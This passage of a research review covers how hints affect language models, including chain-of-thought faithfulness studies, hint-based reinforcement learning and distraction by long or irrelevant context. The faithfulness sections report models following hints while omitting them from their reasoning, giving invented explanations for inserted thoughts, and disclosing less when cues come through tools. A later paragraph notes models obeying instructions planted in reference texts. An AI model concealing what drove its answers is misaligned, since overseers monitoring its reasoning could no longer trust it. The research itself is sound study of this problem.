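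Average accuracy rose by only 4.4 percentage points, and even this probably overstates the value of the hints. The models retried only questions they had got wrong, so their scores could not fall, and some answers would have improved on a second attempt without any hint. Many of the hints were too general or illogical. Some models that specialized in mathematics invented a continuation of the problem or repeated the same words.

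Longer hints were associated with smaller gains. As with long skill files, difficulty could explain this, since a weak model facing a hard test might write long hints and also fail for other reasons. To check this, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan read 100 examples of similar difficulty. The long hints were mostly rambling and unsuccessful, while short hints about a specific point led to correct answers. This makes difficulty a less likely explanation, but the comparison relies on the researchers' judgement of which examples were similarly difficult.

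According to *HintMR* (2026), an ordered series of hints helped small models solve mathematics problems, even when a small model wrote the hints. In one case, a model with 7 billion parameters got the individual steps right but overlooked a condition that applied to the whole problem. The hints directed it to that condition, and it then reasoned correctly.

### Choosing a useful hint

The hints that worked were usually specific to the problem. Given a list of possible rules or a solved example of a different problem, the solver still had to find the relevant rule. But specific hints can also fail, as they did with GPT-4V, and the small models could not write good ones even when given the correct answer. A good hint also has to address what the solver is missing, which the writer can learn only by looking at how the solver went wrong.

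The solver must also be able to use the hint. To check this, a helper can first ask the person or model which method they would use. If they name the wrong method, a hint that names the right one is worth trying. If they already know the right method, as the models did with the Tower of Hanoi, naming it will not help, and they may instead need to write out more steps, split the task into shorter parts or let a computer do the calculation.

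## Hints that state the answer, right or wrong

A hint that names a method helps only a solver who can carry out the method, but anyone told that the answer is 42 can write down 42 without solving anything. An answer hint can therefore raise the score even if the reasoning gets no better. In the fraction experiments by Liu and colleagues, the people who mainly asked their assistant for answers solved the fewest problems once they no longer had it.

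Wrong answer hints are useful for research. If a model switches to a hinted wrong answer that it rarely gives without the hint, the hint probably caused the switch. Researchers can then check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint.

### Asking the same question with and without a hint

In the usual experiment, a model answers the same question twice, the second time with a suggested answer such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". Suppose the model picks C without the suggestion and B with it. If it cites the professor's opinion as a reason for choosing B, it has acknowledged the hint. If it gives only other reasons, researchers usually call its reasoning unfaithful, meaning that the reasoning does not reflect what led to the answer.

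acknowledgement rate = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all answers that switched to the hint

Turpin and colleagues introduced this design in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that some of their prompts attributed an answer to an expert, and others contained examples whose correct answers followed a positional pattern. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that these features changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention them.

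Researchers at Anthropic tried six kinds of hint on reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged 25% of the hints that changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the models were not simply being brief. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases where reasoning models followed a hint while writing that they saw none.

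### Correct and wrong hints on four tests

The options in a multiple-choice question are already a partial hint, so *Unspoken Hints* (Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues, 2025) used problems that required the model to produce its own answer. The study tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Flash on 100 problems from each of four tests: AIME, MATH-500, GSM-Hard (hard arithmetic word problems) and UniADILR (logic).

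Each hint attributed the answer either to a professor or to a line of "restricted data" that someone had apparently forgotten to delete. On the mathematics tests, the professor's answer could be a plain number or an expression with two or four operators. If the answer were 42, the hint might give it as 6 × 9 − 12.

Correct hints helped most where the models were weakest. On the logic test, Gemini's average accuracy across the different wordings rose from 41% to 82%, and GPT-4o's rose from 34% to 62%. Wrong hints lowered Gemini's average on GSM-Hard from 68% to 45%, and GPT-4o's from 68% to 58%. Gemini's results on GSM-Hard depended heavily on the wording:

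| Hint | Accuracy with correct hint | Hint mentioned | Accuracy with wrong hint | Hint mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor, plain number | 89% | 11% | 45% | 63% |
| Professor, two operators | 84% | 92% | 31% | 89% |
| Professor, four operators | 85% | 89% | 30% | 93% |
| Leaked plain number | 87% | 1% | 74% | 9% |

Gemini usually mentioned hints written as expressions but often used correct plain numbers without mentioning them. A model has to work out an expression, which it does in its reasoning, but it can simply copy a plain number. GPT-4o mentioned expressions less often, in 26–39% of its answers on GSM-Hard and 7–15% on MATH-500 when the hint was correct.

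Marioriyad and colleagues suggest that models mention the professor because their training rewards pleasing people, and don't mention leaked data because training also makes them censor themselves. They didn't test this explanation. The leaked line also included a note about removing it before prompting the model, which could itself discourage the model from mentioning the leak.

The study counted mentions of the hint across all valid answers, including those the hint had not changed. Gemini solved 92% of MATH-500 without help, so it may often have ignored a correct hint and had nothing to acknowledge. On that test, it mentioned the professor's plain number in 2% of its answers when the number was right and in 48% when it was wrong. A model has reason to discuss a hint that conflicts with its own result. Young cites Cornish and Rogers, who similarly found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6%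 of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

### Outputs that dropped out of the score

The models had to put their steps and answer between specified tags, within a limit of 3,000 tokens. Marioriyad and colleagues calculated accuracy only from outputs in this format, and hints changed the number of such outputs. The last column of this table multiplies the two published percentages.

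| Gemini 2 Flash | Valid outputs out of 100 | Accuracy among valid outputs | Valid and correct out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, no hint | 73 | 68% | 50 |
| AIME, wrong number from professor | 35 | 63% | 22 |
| AIME, correct leaked number | 53 | 92% | 49 |
| MATH-500, no hint | 93 | 92% | 86 |
| MATH-500, wrong leaked number | 71 | 94% | 67 |

On AIME, the professor's wrong number seems to lower Gemini's accuracy by only about six points, but the number of valid correct answers fell by more than half. On MATH-500, a wrong leaked number even seems to raise accuracy. The accuracies in different rows come from different sets of problems, and if Gemini failed to finish mainly on the hard ones, the remaining problems were easier. It may have failed to finish because it used up its tokens trying to reconcile its own result with the hint.

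The last column doesn't show the true effect either, because an invalid output may still have contained the right answer. The gain on the logic test is more certain because at least 92 of Gemini's outputs were valid both with and without correct hints. Valid correct answers rose from 38 to 75 with the professor's hint and to 80 with the leaked one.

### Ruling out a leaked answer

A skill file, a memory or a worked example that contains the answer will also raise scores, and the gain will look like better reasoning. Researchers testing an aid therefore have to check whether it contains the answer. A text search catches the obvious cases but would miss an answer of 42 written as 6 × 9 − 12.

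Researchers can run a stronger check by replacing the answer in the aid with a wrong one and leaving everything else unchanged. If the model's answer changes to match, the model was copying. If it still answers correctly, the rest of the aid or the model's own ability must have been enough. Researchers can also give the model only the answer, which shows how much of the gain copying alone would produce.

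### Newer models

Young gave 12 open reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions with wrong hints of the same six kinds as in Anthropic's study. The models switched to the suggested answer in 10,276 cases, and Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, found that their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size hardly predicted it. Models acknowledged the hint least often when it claimed they had given the same answer in an earlier conversation (35.5%), and most often when the answer supposedly came from unauthorized access to the answer key (79.4%).

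These figures are much higher than Anthropic's. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the hints it followed, compared with 39% in Anthropic's study. Young's hints were more explicit, and the judge may have been more lenient. In Young's study, the rate for Qwen3.5-27B was 68.3% when Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge, but 98.9% when a keyword search was used and three other models decided unclear cases. Comparing rates from studies with different judges therefore can't show whether models are becoming more open about hints.

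A user who sees only the final answer is much less likely to see the hint mentioned. A keyword search found a mention of the hint in the reasoning about 87.5% of the time, but in the final answer only 28.6% of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this gap as suppression, though a final answer normally leaves out most of the reasoning.

An agent may also come across a hint in an email or a stored note. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, using cues about a user's preferences, such as political leanings, rather than hints that stated the answer. They tested 15 open models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. When an answer matched the user's preference, every model was less likely to have written that it was tailoring the answer if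 the cue came from a tool than if it was in the user's message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. Models also wrote this less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material, such as a series of emails, than when a summary stated it.

Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap. If answer hints work the same way, a wrong figure in an agent's memory store could influence its answer and leave less trace in its reasoning than the same figure in a user's message.

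### A thought inserted into the reasoning

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, put the hint in the model's own reasoning instead of in the question. They asked for lists that would almost certainly include a particular entry, such as Albert Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They then started the model's reasoning with a thought about leaving that entry out. The reason in that thought was either plausible (pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name) or extreme (hatred of humans). Afterwards, they asked the model why it had not mentioned Einstein.

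| Model | Entry listed, no inserted thought | Entry listed, extreme / plausible thought | Thought disclosed when asked, extreme / plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% / 43.6% | 5.1% / 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% / 7.1% | 17.9% / 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% / 13.9% | 1.0% / 14.2% |

The models usually followed the inserted thought and then gave a different explanation, such as wanting to cover a range of fields. The model attributed the omission to the user when the researchers put the same instruction in the user's message, but to its own decision when the instruction was in its reasoning.

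The disclosure rates may be somewhat too low, because Hao and colleagues seem to have asked the follow-up question after every response, including those that listed Einstein and so had no omission to explain. This would affect DeepSeek-R1 most, since it listed Einstein most often.

In this experiment, the inserted thought was visible in the original reasoning but missing from the later explanation, so asking a model why it gave an answer is a poor substitute for reading its reasoning. But the earlier experiments show that a hint can be missing from the reasoning too. To find out which aid a model used, it is safer to remove or change each aid and see whether the answer changes.

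### When the omission matters less

Reasoning can leave something out and still be accurate about what it includes. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that tests with hints often misclassify incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. They ran the same hinted questions many times and found that gemma-3-4b, a small Google model, had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the professor's hint at least once in 16 attempts.

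A model that mentions the hint in just 13% of attempts, independently each time, has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.87¹⁶) of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. Someone who reads a single response would usually see no mention of the hint, so a high rate across 16 attempts is less reassuring than it sounds. For answers given in metadata or marked with black squares, extra attempts barely helped the small models.

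Zaman and Srivastava's other main experiment is more convincing. They took reasoning that a model had written after seeing a hint, but that never mentioned the hint, and attached it to the same question without the hint. This made the suggested answer more likely, so the hint had worked partly through the written steps and not only through what *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls a shortcut from the prompt to the answer.

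METR, a non-profit organization that evaluates AI systems, gives a stronger reply in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). A model can use a plain answer hint without writing anything down, so its failure to mention the hint is weak evidence about tasks that do require written reasoning. METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. In one, the answer was the length of a piece of text plus 4,002. In another, two colleagues discussed a brainteaser whose solution, plus four, gave the answer. METR paired the clues with mathematics problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts and whose answers it could not easily guess, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue.

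METR examined 21,272 responses in which the clue was too complex to use without written reasoning. In only three did the model plausibly neither show its steps nor mention the clue. Models did not reliably write that they were using a clue, but their steps revealed it. Across easy and hard clues, another model that read the reasoning without seeing the clue detected 99.3% of the cases where the solver had used one, and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the cases with no clue. METR needed an unusual prompt to make the models use the clues consistently, which may also have made them more likely to disclose that they were using them.

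How much a model can do without written reasoning is changing quickly. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, GPT-6 Astra had to answer immediately and still scored 89% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 64% for GPT-5.5. On competition mathematics, the scores were 77% and 39%. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, quote OpenAI's statement that the range of tasks Astra can do without written reasoning "is greatly expanded". Astra's written reasoning may no longer show any trace of some hints that the models of 2025 had to work through in writing. METR's argument still applies to tasks too long for Astra to do without written reasoning, but there are fewer of them.

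## Hints used in training and then withdrawn

Developers also give models hints during training and then withdraw them, aiming to make the models do better on their own. Published experiments, mostly with small models and mathematics problems, show that this can work, but the hints usually add less than the rest of the training. People who practise with an AI assistant, by contrast, often do worse once it is gone.

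### Why a model learns nothing from a problem it always fails

In reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, a model attempts a problem, a program checks the final answer, and training makes successful attempts more likely. A widely used version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt each problem several times. A correct attempt earns a reward of 1 and an incorrect one earns 0. The software then scores each attempt against the others in its group:

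advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards in the group

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one of eight attempts is correct, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The correct attempt then has an advantage of about 2.6, and each wrong one about −0.4. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. (The software adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.)

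If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *G* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴳ

With eight attempts and *p* = 0.01, this is about 8%. A hint that raises *p* to 0.2 increases it to about 83%.

A hint can also make a problem too easy. If all eight attempts in a group succeed, their rewards are equal, just as they are when all eight fail. Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, therefore use the chance that a group contains both successes and failures, 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴳ − *p*ᴳ, where *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds and *G* is the number of attempts in the group. This chance is highest at *p* = 0.5 and equally low at 0.01 and 0.99.

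Many problems are too hard for a model to learn from without help. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model, failed all 32 attempts at more than half the problems in one common training set.

Giving a model part of a solution can make it much more likely to solve the problem. Suppose a solution has two halves and the model gets each half right once in 100 attempts. It then solves the whole problem about once in 10,000 attempts, but about once in 100 if someone supplies the first half.

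Developers could instead train the model to imitate complete solutions. When Qu and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, its score on the 2025 AIME fell from 48.1% to 33.9%. They think the solutions were too different from how the model reasons. With a hint, the model writes the rest of the solution and learns from its own attempts.

### Four ways to give the hint

In *QuestA*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a model on questions that included the beginning of a worked solution. They started with 26,000 problems that another small model had solved at most once in eight attempts. They first included half of each solution, then a quarter.

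In *Scaf-GRPO*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) give the model hints only when it fails. The model trains without hints for the first 15% of the steps, because it may learn to solve some problems by itself. After that, if every attempt at a problem fails, the software reveals hints piece by piece. The first hints name a relevant concept or formula, the next outline a plan, and the last give a calculation step. As soon as an attempt succeeds, it replaces one failed attempt in the group, so the advantages are no longer all zero.

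Developers have used a similar method to train a commercial image-reading model, Keye-VL 1.5. According to the *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025), they gave the model hints at five levels, from a core concept to the complete solution, and used the lowest level that worked.

In Liao and colleagues' SAGE method, the model writes its own hints. When all its attempts at a problem fail, it reads the reference solution and writes a plan, then tries again with only the plan. If it still fails, it writes a more detailed plan.

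POPE, a method from Qu and colleagues, uses the opening of a reference solution, called a prefix, as a hint. The researchers chose problems that the model had failed in all 128 attempts and looked for the shortest prefix that led to at least one success. They then trained the model on equal numbers of problems with and without the prefix.

### Scores without the hints

All scores in this table come from tests without hints. "Trained without hints" means reinforcement learning on the same problems. HMMT is the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament.

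| Method and base model | Test | Before training | Trained without hints | Trained with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuestA, Nemotron-1.5B | Five mathematics tests | 53.1% | 60.4% | 63.3% |
| Scaf-GRPO, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Seven mathematics tests | 27.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| SAGE, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Six mathematics tests | 37.8% | 41.1% | 42.3% |
| POPE, Qwen3-4B-Instruct | AIME 2025 | 48.1% | 61.9% | 62.0% |
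| POPE, Qwen3-4B-Instruct | HMMT 2025 | 29.1% | 37.0% | 40.5% |

Most of the improvement came from training on the problems, not from the hints. QuestA's headline gain is ten points, for example, but training on the same problems without hints gave seven of them. Hints did speed up QuestA's training. With them, the model reached 61.1% after 1,100 steps, slightly more than it reached without them in 2,000.

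The gain from Scaf-GRPO is the largest in the table but may not be reliable. The model attempted each test problem only once, and its rise from 30.0% to 43.3% on the 2024 AIME means it solved four more problems out of 30. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces results from Liao and colleagues, who tried Scaf-GRPO with different training problems and averaged scores over 16 attempts at each test problem. Scaf-GRPO did no better than training without hints, averaging 21.5% against 21.9% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 41.0% against 41.1% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Zhang and colleagues had reported a gain of 2.7 points for the same Llama model.

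POPE helped most on the hard training problems themselves. The runs in the table trained on 256 hard problems and about 1,000 easier ones. Without hints, the model solved 2.2% of the hard problems per attempt after training, compared with 13.6% when it trained on the hard ones alone. The easier problems supplied nearly all the successes, so training kept improving the model on those. With hints, it solved 14.0% even with the easier problems included.

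Revealing the critical steps of a solution can be more useful than revealing its opening. *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (Fang and Shi, 2026) compares two methods of training Nemotron-1.5B with hints. StepHint revealed the first quarter of the steps in each solution, while PieceHint revealed the steps that seemed most critical. On six mathematics tests without hints, the models averaged 58.8% after StepHint and 62.6% after PieceHint. Fang and Shi explain that the first steps are often routine, while the key idea may come in the middle.

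### Fading the hints

A model that always trains with hints may learn to solve only problems that come with hints. In QuestA, a model given half of each solution throughout training scored 60.3%, about the same as one trained without hints. The score rose to 63.3% when the researchers cut the hint to a quarter of the solution after the first 100 of 2,000 steps. Adding a third stage with no hints brought no further gain.

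The third stage may have been unnecessary because a quarter of the solution helped so little. Before training, Nemotron-1.5B failed all eight attempts at 3,812 of the 26,000 problems when given no hint, 3,155 when given a quarter of the solution, and only 143 when given half. The model therefore spent most of its training on problems almost as hard as the originals.

Scaf-GRPO also worked better when training began without hints. When the model received them from the start, its average score was 9.2% lower in relative terms, at about 46%. This was only one percentage point higher than with no hints at all.

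*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) compares a model that always trained with a worked solution with one that received the solution only after failing. The model that always had the solution did slightly better when the test also included one (95.2% against 93.8%). The other model reasoned better without a solution and was misled less by one with its steps shuffled. Its training also included an extra step, in which it learned to answer the original questions with the successful answers it had produced after seeing a solution.

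Qu and colleagues tested why practice with a prefix carries over to the original problem. Their usual instructions let the model go back over the prefix before continuing. In one experiment, they told it not to repeat or refer to any part of the prefix. The model then solved more of the training problems with the prefix but fewer without it. A model that restates and checks the supplied steps is probably practising work it will later have to do alone.

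### Measuring dependence on a hint

Xia and colleagues calculate how much a correct solution depends on its hint. They compare how likely the model is to write exactly that solution with and without the hint:

hint reliance = log(probability with the hint) − log(probability without it)

A reliance of zero means the model is equally likely to write the solution with or without the hint. A hint such as "try factoring the left-hand side" suggests something the model might have tried anyway. A hint that gives the factors does the step for the model, so the solution that follows may be very unlikely without it.

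They then prove a lower limit on the model's success rate without the hint:

success rate without the hint ≥ success rate with the hint × e^(−average reliance of correct solutions)

If a hint raises success to 50% and the average reliance is 1, the model must succeed at least 18% of the time without the hint. If the average reliance is 10, that minimum falls to about 0.002%.

This limit applies to the model before further training, so the theorem doesn't prove that low reliance leads to better training. Xia and colleagues tested that separately. In their method, HiLL, a second model reads a failed attempt and the reference solution, then writes hints. This second model gets a higher reward when a hint produces a mixture of right and wrong attempts and when the right attempts have low reliance.

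| Training | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| No hints | 21.9% | 41.1% |
| HiLL without the penalty for reliance | 23.7% | 42.7% |
| HiLL with the penalty | 24.6% | 44.2% |

Reliance on the hints rose steadily during training without the penalty. When the penalty was applied, the hints became shorter and more general. For a problem about the path traced by the intersection of two moving lines, the penalized hint was to introduce a parameter and then eliminate it. The unpenalized hint set up the coordinates and specified which equations to write. The model succeeded 13% of the time with the penalized hint and 38% with the unpenalized one, so a hint that helps more with the problem at hand can be worse for training.

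The table compares the methods after equal numbers of training steps, not equal computing time, even though each HiLL step took 2.6 to 3.8 times as long as a step without hints. The researchers also chose the version of each model that scored best on the tests, which probably makes the scores somewhat too high.

*Don't Tell the Answer, Truly Guide the Reasoning During RL Rollouts* also reports good results with abstract guidance instead of partial answers. But it changed the training objective at the same time, so the results may not be due to the guidance alone.

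### Where the benefit stops

In some recent experiments, success with a hint or a new habit did not carry over. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) measured reliance on hints about how to set up physics problems and found values of 400 to 580 for the correct solutions. Since e^(−400) is about 10^(−174), the guarantee is too weak to be useful here. The model would almost never have written those particular solutions by itself, though such hints may still be useful for training.

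The same paper also tried to teach a model to ask itself setup questions, using 210 correct solutions that began with questions written by Claude Sonnet 5. The model learned to ask questions in 99.5% of its attempts, but those attempts succeeded only 2.0% of the time, compared with 2.6% for attempts without questions.

Hints may also help a model learn the training problems without helping it solve very different ones. *The Generalization Spectrum* (2026) compares models trained on programming problems with no hints, with pseudocode (an outline of a program), or with the name of the key idea. The models given hints learned the training problems faster. When models had learned those problems equally well, they did about the same on close variations, such as the same problem with a different story, but the ones trained with hints did worse on more distant problems. A developer who uses hints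 and stops training at a fixed score may therefore save time but get a less general model.

Researchers also disagree about whether to adjust hints during training. Liao and colleagues got better results when the current version of the model kept rewriting its hints than when the hints stayed fixed. *Learning from Unreachable Rewards* (2026) favours fixed hints for recommendation systems, which predict what a user will choose next. Its method picks the shortest useful prefix for each case once, before reinforcement learning begins. The paper suggests that constant adjustment keeps redirecting training toward whichever cases are hardest at the moment. Both results may be right, since one concerns the wording of plans in mathematics and the other concerns the length of prefixes in recommendation.

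All these methods for mathematics need a reference solution during training, so they can't directly teach a model to solve a problem that nobody has solved. Qu and colleagues also expect that hints won't be enough when a model lacks the knowledge a solution requires. The developer may then have to teach the model that knowledge first.

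## How added text distracts a model

Hints, notes and instruction files all lengthen the text a model has to read. A stale note or a hint that gives the wrong answer can mislead the model, and a context file can make it more expensive to run. Added text can also lower accuracy even when all of it is true, because some of it looks relevant but isn't, or because there is too much of it. As a model works, it also adds its own text, including mistakes and premature answers, which it then rereads.

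### A sentence that does not matter

Suppose Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years. Twenty years ago, Claire's father was three times as old as Jessica. How old is Jessica now? The answer is 24, and the sentence about the father does not affect it.

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, added irrelevant sentences to 100 easy word problems to make a test called GSM-IC. An early OpenAI model, code-davinci-002, reasoned step by step and solved 95% of the original problems but only 72.4% of the altered ones. Each problem had about 40 altered versions, and the model solved every version for only 6 of the 100 problems.

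The model answered 63.1% of problems correctly when the added sentence was on the same topic as the problem, and 80.7% when it was on another topic, such as somebody's shoe size. The model sometimes used the irrelevant number in its calculation, but it could also go wrong without using it. In one problem, a bar of soap costs $8 and lasts two months, so a year's supply costs $48. After an extra sentence about a neighbour who buys shampoo every ten months, the model answered $96, as if each bar lasted one month.

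Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information raised its score from 72.4% to 77.8%. Taking the most common of 20 answers raised it to 88.1%.

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) introduces a harder test called GSM-NoOp, which adds clauses that seem to call for a calculation but don't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

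| Model | Without the extra clause | With the extra clause |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Some of these clauses could be read as relevant. One question asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The intended answer leaves out the donation, but a careful person might wonder whether to subtract it. The test therefore partly measures how a model interprets an oddly worded question.

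*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) rebuilt this test to check whether the extra length caused the drop in accuracy. An added clause without numbers had no measurable effect. A clause with numbers that played no part in the story's arithmetic lowered accuracy by 5 to 7 points, and a seemingly relevant clause lowered it by about 10. At this length, the clause's content affects accuracy much more than the added length does.

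Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* that reasoning models keep their high accuracy on the 2023 test even when they reason for longer. Training may have helped, since Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* that models trained on problems with strong distractors did better, including on kinds of problem they had not been trained on.

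Distractors still lower models' scores on harder tests. On the Bengali word problems in *DAGGER* (2026), reasoning models lost 14 to 20 points and ordinary models lost up to 41. The reasoning models also used about five times as many tokens. The best of them was Qwen3-8B, a small model, so the strongest current models might lose much less.

A stray instruction can distract a model differently from a stray fact, because the model may follow it. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) tested whether models could treat a reference text as information and ignore any instructions in it. Without reasoning, larger Qwen3 models did worse at this than smaller ones. Reasoning made models of up to about 32 billion parameters worse and helped only some larger ones. A more capable model may be more likely to follow any instruction it reads, which is a risk when notes or retrieved documents contain instructions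 meant for someone else.

### The same facts in a longer text

To measure the effect of length, researchers have to keep the facts the same and add only padding. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, put all the facts for a problem at the start of the text and the question at the end, with unrelated essays in between. They also asked the models to repeat the problem word for word. With about 30,000 tokens in total, Llama 3.1 8B could still find the facts, repeating 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, but it used them less well, and its accuracy at answering the problems was 24.2 points lower than with no padding.

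Part of the explanation may lie in the attention heads, which collect information from earlier tokens. Each head gives every earlier token a share of its attention, and the shares add up to 1. Suppose that an important token attracts 100 times as much attention as an ordinary one. If there are *n* ordinary tokens, its share is:

share of the important token = 100 ÷ (100 + *n*)

If an attention head gives one important token 100 times as much weight as each irrelevant token, the important token gets half of the attention when there are 100 irrelevant tokens, but only 1% when there are 9,900. The head can make up for this by favouring the important token more strongly, but it has to learn to do so during training.

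Du and colleagues tested this explanation by masking the padding, which means that the models could not attend to it at all. The important tokens then had no extra competition, but accuracy still fell:

| Task | Llama, no padding | Llama, 30,000 masked tokens | Mistral, no padding | Mistral, 30,000 masked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three listed numbers | 97.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
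| Word problems | 86.1% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
| Multiple-choice exam | 62.8% | 41.7% | 53.8% | 42.0% |
| Programming | 57.3% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 26.9% |

Competition for attention therefore can't be the whole cause. The masked tokens still put a large distance between the facts and the question, and such distances are rare in training data. In another experiment, Du and colleagues put the facts right before the question and 30,000 blank spaces before both. This kept the distance short, but the models could attend to the spaces. Accuracy fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral. The researchers conclude that length alone does harm, although each experiment left one of these two possible causes in place.

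Larger models lost much less. With 30,000 spaces between the facts and the question, GPT-4o lost 7 points on word problems and 1 on the multiple-choice exam, and still added the listed numbers perfectly. Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on word problems.

The effect persists. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tested models on logical proofs of different depths. When the researchers asked for shallow and deep proofs from the same text, length and depth each lowered accuracy by a similar amount. Length had at first seemed to explain almost all of the failures, but in that comparison deeper proofs also came with longer texts.

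A long text can also make a model reason less. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), a few hundred tokens of distracting text shortened the reasoning of Qwen3.5-27B by 18% on average, and longer texts halved it. Accuracy fell mostly on problems of medium and high difficulty, where the model presumably needed the missing steps.

Du and colleagues reduced the distraction by having the model copy out the relevant facts, then solve the problem from that copy alone. On word problems padded with 26,250 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's score from 35.5% to 66.7%. Its score also rose from 70.6% to 76.2% without padding, so some of the benefit came from restating the problem. The copy works like a good note, except that it replaces the long text instead of adding to it.

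### Mistakes already on the page

During a long task, a model reads its own earlier answers, including the wrong ones. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, using a task that needs no planning. The model has a list of common words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn it receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "apple" is 12 and "chair" is −30, receiving "apple" and then "chair" gives totals of 12 and then −18.

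Almost all the models got the first turn right. But within 15 turns, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models in the main test, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A model that was right 99% of the time on every turn would take about 69 turns to reach that point. Accuracy per turn also fell as the task went on. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the decline was not just old errors carried forward.

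The cause could have been the growing length of the history or the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy on turn 100. When the history had no mistakes, larger models did better, and those with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost always right. But these large models did worse as the researchers planted more mistakes.

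Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. Training teaches a language model to predict what is likely to come next, and a list full of wrong totals is likely to continue with another wrong total.

Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not have this problem with earlier mistakes, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to look for the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. The software also deleted their reasoning after each turn, and their new reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers. Greater model size largely solved the separate problem of length in this task.

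Telling a model to check its last total before continuing was less effective than showing it only its most recent turns. The checks helped Gemma 3 models in the early turns but filled up the context window sooner. Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing from them and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking. However, showing only the most recent turns is possible only when the older turns contain nothing the model still needs.

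The researchers also looked for the same pattern in published records of failed agents. They estimate that it played a part in about 20% of failures on a test of general assistants, 33% on a shopping test and 48% on a test of simulated household tasks. The estimates are rough because they rely on the researchers' reading of notes about each failure. An agent may also have repeated a mistake because it was unable to do the step in the first place.

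Reasoning may stop a model from imitating its earlier mistakes, but the mistakes stay in the record, and even a model that reasons well on every turn can go wrong by relying on one. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) gives agents long data-analysis jobs in which later questions build on earlier ones. Problems with using earlier work caused 52% of GPT-5.4's failures and 69% of Kimi K2.6's. The most common of these problems was a step that was correct in itself but started from a wrong result.

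### Answers given too soon

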